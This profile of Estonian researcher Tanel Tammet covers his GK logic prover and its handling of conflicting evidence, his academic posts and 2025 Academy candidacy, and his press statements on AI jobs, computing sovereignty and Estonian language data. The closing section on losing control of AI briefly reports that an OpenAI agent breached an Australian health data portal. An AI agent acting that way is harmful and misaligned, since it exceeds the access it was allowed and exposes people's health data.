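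In one example, a "red foozer" is 312,435 metres long, the surrounding text mentions barners, the sun and a huge robot, and the question is whether the foozer is shorter than 312,546 metres. Foozers don't exist, so the answer has to come from the text. The developers said the pipeline could answer relatively simple questions on its own, and meant it mainly for research on combining logic with language models.

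A year later the same four people published *Experiments with LLMs for converting language to logic* (2024), in which they turned to large language models for the translation step. Tammet is the first author of both papers.

### Conflicting evidence about a premise

Confer had an inconsistency that its developers noticed in 2021. Take three statements about an animal called a:

- a is a bird (0.5)
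- a is not a bird (0.5)
- birds fly (0.9)

Confer returned 0 for "a is a bird", because the evidence for and against it cancelled out. For "a flies", it returned 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, because it checked for opposing evidence only at the final question, and no premise leads to "a does not fly".

The method that Tammet published in August 2026 weighs the evidence for and against each intermediate statement before using it in the next step. In the example, the evidence for and against "a is a bird" cancels out, so the rule gives a result of 0 for "a flies". If the denial had a confidence of only 0.2, a confidence of 0.3 would remain and the result would be 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

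GK now reports four numbers for an answer. In the simplest case, with total support p for a statement and q against it, they are:

- support for: p − q, or 0 if q is larger
- support against: q − p, or 0 if p is larger
- conflict: the smaller of p and q
- ignorance: 1 minus the larger of p and q

The four values always add up to 1. For instance, with p = 0.7 and q = 0.4, GK outputs 0.3, 0, 0.4 and 0.3. In the bird example, "a is a bird" gets 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, while "a flies" gets 0, 0, 0 and 1. A single score would be 0 in both cases, so it would not distinguish disagreement between sources from a complete lack of usable evidence. GK also names the disputed premise, so the user knows what to check.

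Tammet's subtraction assumes that the evidence on the two sides overlaps as much as possible, which leaves the least support. If the two sides were independent, "a is a bird" would keep support of 0.25 and "a flies" would get 0.225. With the smallest possible overlap, the figures would be 0.5 and 0.45. Possible answers for "a flies" therefore range from 0, the new and most cautious answer, to 0.45, the old one.

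GK's results measure how much support is left after opposing evidence cancels out. Tammet says explicitly that they are not probabilities of truth. If the confidences were probabilities, the result of 0 would be strange. If a has a 50% chance of being a bird, it also has a 50% chance of not being one, so the first two statements would agree and a would fly with a probability of at least 45%. GK's approach makes sense for reports from sources that contradict each other, but it would be a mistake to give it real frequencies in this form and read the result as a forecast.

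The same paper corrects how GK combines proofs that share a premise. In one example there are two proofs that Carl smokes, with values of 0.08 and 0.096, and both rely on the premise that Bob influences Carl, which has a confidence of 0.2. The formula for independent proofs gives about 0.168. This is too high because both proofs fail if Bob does not influence Carl. The corrected formula divides the overlap by the confidence of the shared premise:

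0.08 + 0.096 − (0.08 × 0.096) / 0.2 = 0.1376

Confer had used a rule of thumb based on the number of shared premises, and got 0.1201. ProbLog, a widely used system for probabilistic logic, also gives 0.1376.

### Tests and comparisons

Most of the tests in the August paper check whether GK calculates what its definitions require. GK passed all 45 cases in one suite of examples with known answers. Tammet also compared 43 of its answers from another set with those of a separate simulator that uses the same definitions but does not run GK. By the paper's classification, 30 agreed, three differed, and the simulator could not handle the other ten. GK had flagged two of the three differing answers as fallbacks, meaning that it used a simpler calculation because it could not complete the full one.

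A set of benchmark problems by Vladimir Lifschitz is stronger evidence because Lifschitz set the correct answers himself. GK reached six of the seven conclusions, one of them through a flagged fallback. It failed to conclude that exactly one of two blocks was not on the table. GK checks exceptions one at a time and cannot search for the smallest set of exceptions that would explain the facts.

GK did much worse on a chain of nine certain links and a rule, with a confidence of 0.9, that combines two links into a longer one. There are many ways to get from one end to the other, so the resulting confidence should be close to 1. GK kept a single proof that used the rule eight times and returned 0.9⁸, or 0.43.

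GK mostly agrees with other systems when all the evidence points the same way. Two independent causes with confidences of 0.5 and 0.6 give 0.8 in GK, ProbLog and three other probabilistic systems. The results diverge when there is opposing evidence. In one example, a rule with a confidence of 0.9 says that a bird flies unless it is injured, and the injury has support of 0.7 for it and 0.3 against it. GK reduces the support for the injury to 0.4 and applies the rule in the remaining 0.6, which gives 0.54. In the version that Tammet wrote for ProbLog, the evidence against the injury has no effect, so the result is (1 − 0.7) × 0.9 = 0.27. He attributes the difference to the two systems calculating different things, not to an error in either. The paper has no real cases with known outcomes, which would be needed to decide which calculation is more useful.

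GK did show a practical advantage with contradictory input. Tammet gave the systems conflicting evidence about one object and asked about a fact about another that was certain. GK answered with full confidence. Clingo and DLV gave no answer because they found no consistent interpretation of the input. PASTA, a probabilistic system, stopped with an error.

The main weakness is that GK can be wrong without warning. It normally flags a fallback, but it can miss one, for instance when it fails to detect opposing evidence. It also applies rules in one direction only. Suppose a is a penguin with confidence 0.9 and not a bird with confidence 0.8, all penguins are birds, and penguins swim. If a is not a bird, it can't be a penguin, so the evidence against its being a bird ought to weaken the conclusion that a swims, but GK still returns that conclusion with confidence 0.9 and no flag.

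Another weakness is that GK takes the input confidences as given, though they may not be calibrated. Statements with a confidence of 0.8 may not be true 80% of the time. GK also treats a statement entered twice as two separate pieces of evidence. If one website copies a claim from another and both versions are in the knowledge base, the claim will look better supported than it is.

### The case for a separate prover

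Tammet prepared the August paper with help from Claude and GPT models, which he used to draft code for experiments and figures, edit the text and review drafts. Such models can now also do much of the reasoning that he once wanted a prover to supply. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, describes language models that write machine-checked proofs. The model searches for a proof and a separate program checks every step, which catches wrong guesses. That weakens the case for using a prover such as GK to search for proofs, though checking them still depends on formal logic.

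A proof that uses default rules is harder to check than one without them. A program can verify each step, but the conclusion also depends on there being no proof of an exception, and no method can confirm this in every case. Sometimes a finite model in which the exception is false would be enough to confirm it. Tammet's thesis work enabled a program to build finite models of this kind.

Checking a proof, however thoroughly, does not test its premises. "Pingu flies" follows from "all birds fly" and "Pingu is a bird", even though the first premise is false. To answer everyday questions with logic, a person or a program first has to translate English sentences into logic. The translation may be wrong, or the original sentence may be false.

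Translating natural language into logic is getting easier. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) call it a longstanding challenge for humans and machines, but use a new benchmark to show the strengths of language models. Other researchers have built hybrids of the kind Tammet proposed in 2020. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) cites LINC, which combines language models with first-order provers, and Logic-LM, which combines them with symbolic solvers.

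GK is most useful when some premises are false. It can weigh contradictory statements and identify the one in dispute, while a proof checker only checks whether the conclusion follows. But GK can't determine whether 0.9 is the right confidence for "birds fly". If a language model supplies the confidence values, GK's answers will depend on how well that model assesses the reliability of its sources. Tammet compared GK only with other logic systems, so it is still unknown whether a language model with GK would answer everyday questions better than the same model alone.

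## Present posts and public statements on AI, 2021 to 2026

Tammet is professor of applied artificial intelligence in TalTech's Department of Software Science. TalTech names Ago Luberg as head of its similarly named Applied AI Group. The TalTech library lists a 2011 paper Tammet and Luberg co-wrote on a system that recommends sights to tourists. It also lists Luberg's 2021 doctoral thesis on travel recommendations under Tammet's name, presumably because Tammet supervised it.

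### Teaching, advice and popular science

Most details of his teaching come from the text nominating him for the Estonian Academy of Sciences. He gives a general introduction to IT to large numbers of first-year students. His more advanced courses cover distributed systems, in which many computers work together; semantics and analytic philosophy; and the formalisation of knowledge, which is closest to his work on GK. The nominators also report, without dates, that TalTech has chosen him as lecturer of the year and that students of the IT faculty have voted him their favourite.

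They also name many bodies that he advises or has advised, including the Ministry of Defence's scientific council, an expert group on the adoption of AI in Estonia, the state's working group on electronic voting, the council of the national language technology programme, and the Academy's commissions on cybersecurity and AI. The list mixes past and present memberships, so it doesn't reliably show what he does in 2026. The one commercial entry is a seat on the council of Guardtime, an Estonian data security company, which gives him a business connection to a field in which he also advises the state.

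In 2021 he won second prize in the Estonian Research Council's competition for popularising science. He had been writing for newspapers long before that. The TalTech library has an essay on virtual reality that he wrote for *Eesti Ekspress* in January 1995, when he was still in Gothenburg, and a 1997 article about Bill Clinton's pager messages on the internet. The nominators say he has been among the ten TalTech researchers with the most media coverage for several years in a row. He also holds the Order of the White Star, fifth class.

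### The Academy election

Sirp's *Üheksale akadeemikukohale on 29 kandidaati* (2025) reported that 29 people were standing for nine seats in the Academy that autumn. Tammet was a candidate in artificial intelligence, and the public broadcaster ERR interviewed him for its series on the candidates, *Akadeemikute valimised 2025*.

He was not elected. The members voted on 3 December 2025 and filled seven of the nine seats, as the Estonian Academy of Sciences' *Eesti Teaduste Akadeemia aastaraamat* (2026) confirms:

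| New member | Field |
|---|---|
| Rainis Haller | Mathematics |
| Heikki Junninen | Physics |
| Ivari Ilja | Musical performance |
| Veronika Kalmus | Sociology |
| Meelis Kull | Artificial intelligence |
| Joel Starkopf | Clinical medicine |
| Maarja Öpik | Soil science |

All except Ilja work at the University of Tartu. According to the university, a candidate needed the votes of two-thirds of the members present. A candidate could therefore lose with majority support, so the result alone is weak evidence of how the members judged Tammet.

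Kull was a strong opponent. He had held the Academy's research professorship in AI in 2024 and 2025, and in April 2025 he spoke at its general meeting about the quality of machine learning, so the voters knew his work. He studies calibration, the step missing from GK, and has developed methods to make an AI system's stated probabilities match how often it is right.

### AI in public services

Between 2022 and 2024 Tammet co-wrote four papers on AI in government, all with Richard Dreyling and Ingrid Pappel. The papers are mostly about how public bodies adopt AI and have little to do with theorem proving.

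The first is a systematic review of research on AI in e-government services. The second, from 2023, is about assessing whether an agency is ready for an AI project, and it covers change management and the human side of procurement. One of the two papers from 2024 presents a maturity model for the public sector, which is a scale of stages, from first trials to routine use, that an organisation can use to see where it stands and what to do next. The other 2024 paper reviews the challenges of using generative chatbots in public services.

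Dreyling is first author on all four, and the library links two of them to a dissertation on the same subject, presumably his, so Tammet probably acted as an adviser. Pappel has since become TalTech's vice-rector for academic affairs and, according to the university's AI website, wants AI in every curriculum.

### Statements in the press

Tammet began commenting on AI frequently after 2023. In June 2024 he was one of three experts in *Eesti teadlaste hinnang*, a Postimees article about AI and the future. On 8 February 2025 ERR published an interview with him about language models, Estonian and copyright. The same day it published *Ühispöördumine. Vajame eestikeelne tehisaru jaoks ühiskondlikku kokkulepet*, a joint statement on AI in Estonian that involved Tammet and his TalTech colleague Tanel Alumäe. A television item on the same subject followed in March. In October he wrote *Kui tark on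 tehisaru ja kui lolliks see meid teha võib?* for Postimees, about language models, education and culture.

He explained his reasoning at length in an interview called *Estonia Could Be an AI Leader, Not a Bystander*. The Estonian original appeared on the AI Eesti blog at the technology site Geenius on 27 November 2025, six days before the Academy's vote.

It is unclear from the interview who runs AI Eesti or whether it sells anything, but there are signs that it has something to promote. The web address of the English version contains the word "marketing", and the questions favour building AI infrastructure in Estonia. The interviewer asks whether the country should have its own "AI factories" and, in another question, presumes that nobody can solve the security problem without local capability. Tammet may well hold these views independently, but the interviewer did not press him on cost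 or alternatives. AI Eesti is distinct from Eesti.ai, a government programme that started two months later.

### Jobs and the pace of change

Tammet expects AI to remain mainly an assistant. He accepts that it may change the nature of work in advertising and design, because models already produce very good texts and images. In other fields, he expects it to help people work faster. His example is the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, where language models help officials draft texts and check them against the requirements, leaving the officials more time for other matters. He compares AI to electricity and the internet, which in his view changed how people work without taking their jobs.

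The comparison is only partly convincing. Electricity put lamplighters out of work and the internet did the same to many travel agents, even though total employment grew. This history is a reason to expect there will still be plenty of jobs, but it is little comfort to someone whose own job disappears.

He thinks people will continue to do building, maintenance and in-person work with others for a long time. He cites self-driving cars, which engineers have been developing for over 30 years and which he said were still not ready to replace drivers. He reasoned that more complex tasks would take even longer to automate.

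This example was already out of date. By November 2025 the American company Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. Tammet was right that machines had not replaced drivers in general, since Waymo's cars kept to areas the company had prepared for and people still did nearly all the world's driving.

The inference from self-driving cars to other physical work, such as plumbing or building, is also doubtful. Self-driving cars took so long partly because a driving mistake can kill someone. A warehouse robot that drops a box can pick it up again, so developers can put it to work while it still makes mistakes. And what is difficult for a person may not be difficult for a machine. Tammet makes a similar point in the same interview, saying that nobody can predict which directions will be easy.

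His description of AI as an assistant fits programming less well. By late 2026, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Kull (2026), in *AI research and the collaborative path to broad AI adoption*, cites OpenClaw, with agents running around the clock since January, as an example of how fast such abilities are arriving. The Unemployment Insurance Fund's official still writes the letter with AI's help, whereas someone who hands a day's programming to an agent only sets the task and checks the result.

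The investor Taavet Hinrikus gave a rough idea of the effect in October 2026. He told ERR that one person using AI can now do work for which a company might once have needed five or six people, according to Daily Baltic's *Hinrikus says AI will reach every sector* (2026). For the person who stays, AI is an assistant, as Tammet expected. What happens to the others depends on whether the company takes on five times as much work or employs fewer people. Hinrikus expects new jobs to appear as old ones go. His figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and he has a reason to be impressed by Anthropic's products because he owns shares in the AI company.

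Tammet's optimism about jobs depends on how soon AI advances. He also believes that "everything we can imagine today will be possible at some point", which would have to include the physical work he now considers safe. He expects some advances within a couple of years and others only after decades, and says that nobody knows which will be which. It is therefore hard to be confident that AI will remain an assistant throughout anyone's career.

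### Computing power and data

In the interview, he argues most forcefully against dependence on other countries. A few large companies in America and China own the data centres and models that everyone else uses, and he thinks this gives them control. He wants Estonia to have its own computing power, model development and specialists. He says this could help Estonians build new services with data that stays in the country, let the state keep making its own decisions, and keep essential services running through a cyberattack or a broken internet connection.

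His example is the AI programme in Estonian schools, which uses OpenAI's technology and, he says, sends its data to American servers. He calls it paradoxical that data protection rules allow this data to be stored in America but not in Estonia. This can't be right as a general statement about the law, since EU data protection rules do not forbid storing data in a member state. He may have meant that the Estonian authorities have no legal basis for collecting what pupils type, while OpenAI receives it as part of running the service. That would be a real obstacle, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

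Estonia already has access to some computing power closer to home. In *Ülar Allas*, an opinion piece whose full headline translates as "Estonia's AI factory is in Finland", Allas (2026) points to the AI factory around the LUMI supercomputer as a way for Estonia to take part in European AI development. Allas is a consultant at the University of Tartu's scientific computing centre, so he knows the subject and has a professional interest in people using such machines.

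LUMI addresses Tammet's worry about America and China fairly well, because it is a European machine under European law and researchers could use it to train or adapt a model for Estonian. It does much less for his worry about a crisis, because it is in Finland and Estonia could not use it if its connections abroad failed. For a crisis, the country needs machines on its own soil, but they could be fairly modest, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Tammet did not separate these two needs, and he gave no size or price. The case for a local reserve that can keep essential services going is stronger than the case for an Estonian rival to the big laboratories.

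He also complained that the state was too defensive and should experiment more. The government soon moved in that direction. On 27 January 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal and a group of entrepreneurs launched Eesti.ai, which the Estonian Government's *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs* (2026) describes as a programme to bring AI into all sectors and develop Estonian AI solutions. It starts with education, healthcare and security. Its stated aim of increasing "the value of human labour" closely resembles Tammet's own wording. The launch does not guarantee that the programme will lead to the practical trials he asked for.

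### The Estonian language

Tammet argued that if the popular models handle Estonian badly, people will ask questions in English to get better answers, and over time they will think and communicate more in English too. He offered no figures on how many Estonians do this. The problem should shrink as the models improve.

Poor Estonian in a language model matters more than it did in older language technology. Alumäe, who heads TalTech's Laboratory of Language Technology, explains in TalTech's *The capabilities of large language models have left linguists astounded* that developers used to build a separate model for each task, but one good language model is now enough. So if that model is weak in Estonian, every service built on it will be too.

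Tammet sees the main obstacle as legal. Estonia has several large collections of text, but it is unclear whether developers may train models on them or share them with a company. He wants clear rules quickly.

Ministers had argued about this in public that February. Liisa Pakosta, the minister of justice and digital affairs, wanted AI companies to have free access to Estonian media content, citing the constitutional aim of preserving the language. ERR News' *Ministers rule out giving Estonian content to AI companies for free* reported that Michal and the culture minister, Heidy Purga, rejected the idea. Other opponents said that commercial use requires the copyright holders' permission and fair payment, according to ERR News' *Major media houses restrict access to their content in Estonia's Digar archive*.

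Both sides had a point. With about a million speakers, Estonian is a small market, so a foreign company has little reason to pay much for Estonian texts and may leave them out. But the newspapers that produce good Estonian need to earn a living, and they gain nothing if a chatbot gives away their work. The clear rules Tammet wants would end the uncertainty but could favour either side, and he did not say in the interview who should be paid.

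Estonia has already made nearly four billion words of its corpus freely available to Meta, the owner of Facebook, according to Estonian World's *Estonia's AI gamble*. The Estonian Language Institute is still collecting texts. Aedmaa and Uiboaed (2025), in *Advancing Language Resources*, put its total at 8.03 billion words that November, a little over half of its target of 15 billion. So the texts exist in large numbers, which supports Tammet's view that permission is the harder problem.

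The law was still unclear six months after his interview. Nisu and Vare (2026), in *The Digital Rescue Operation of the Estonian Language*, write that uncertainty over copyright and data protection often hinders the use of language data. They propose separate rules for training an AI system and for using one, and want the state to treat its best language data as a strategic resource. Both work at the Estonian Language Institute, which would benefit from such a change, but they are also specialists, and Nisu heads the institute's work on data law. The Estonian text of their article mentions that the corpora could also serve as a basis for tests of how correct a model's Estonian is. Regular tests would show whether the models are still as weak as Tammet feared.

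ERR News' *Ministry mulling amendment to give AI access to public data in Estonia* describes two options that officials have considered: a corpus that AI developers could use on agreed terms, and an AI platform for the state's own services, built either in Estonia or with other European countries. The corpus would address Tammet's complaint about the law, and the platform is close to the infrastructure he wants.

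### Autonomy and loss of control

In 2021 Tammet published a 15-page chapter, "Autonomous cyber defence capabilities", in a book on how international law applies to autonomous cyber operations. An attack on a network can spread in seconds, so defenders have good reason to let software respond without waiting for a person. But this makes it harder to say who is responsible if the response damages someone else's systems. The chapter's title does not show his position on this issue or on autonomous weapons.

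In the November 2025 interview, Tammet said that AI is "not a threat but an opportunity" when asked how Estonia could avoid falling behind. Neither he nor the interviewer mentioned autonomous weapons, laws to restrict AI or the possibility that people could lose control of advanced systems, so the remark doesn't show what he thinks about them either.

Two other well-known Estonians disagree about the risk of losing control of AI. Dan Bogdanov, a member of the Academy who directs information security research at Cybernetica, dismisses talk of AI that breaks into computers on its own as a smokescreen for more ordinary cyber and economic risks. The headline of ERR's *Dan Bogdanov* (2026) adds that such talk serves stock-market interests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has warned for many years that advanced AI could escape human control, and he helped to found the Future of Life Institute,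 which campaigns on that danger. Daily Baltic notes that Tallinn owns shares in Anthropic, but his warnings began before the company existed, so Bogdanov's explanation does not fit him well. The talk is also not all invention, since an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June 2026. Tammet's worries about foreign servers and broken connections are among the ordinary risks that Bogdanov wants people to notice, but unlike Bogdanov, he did not use them to dismiss the risk of losing control.
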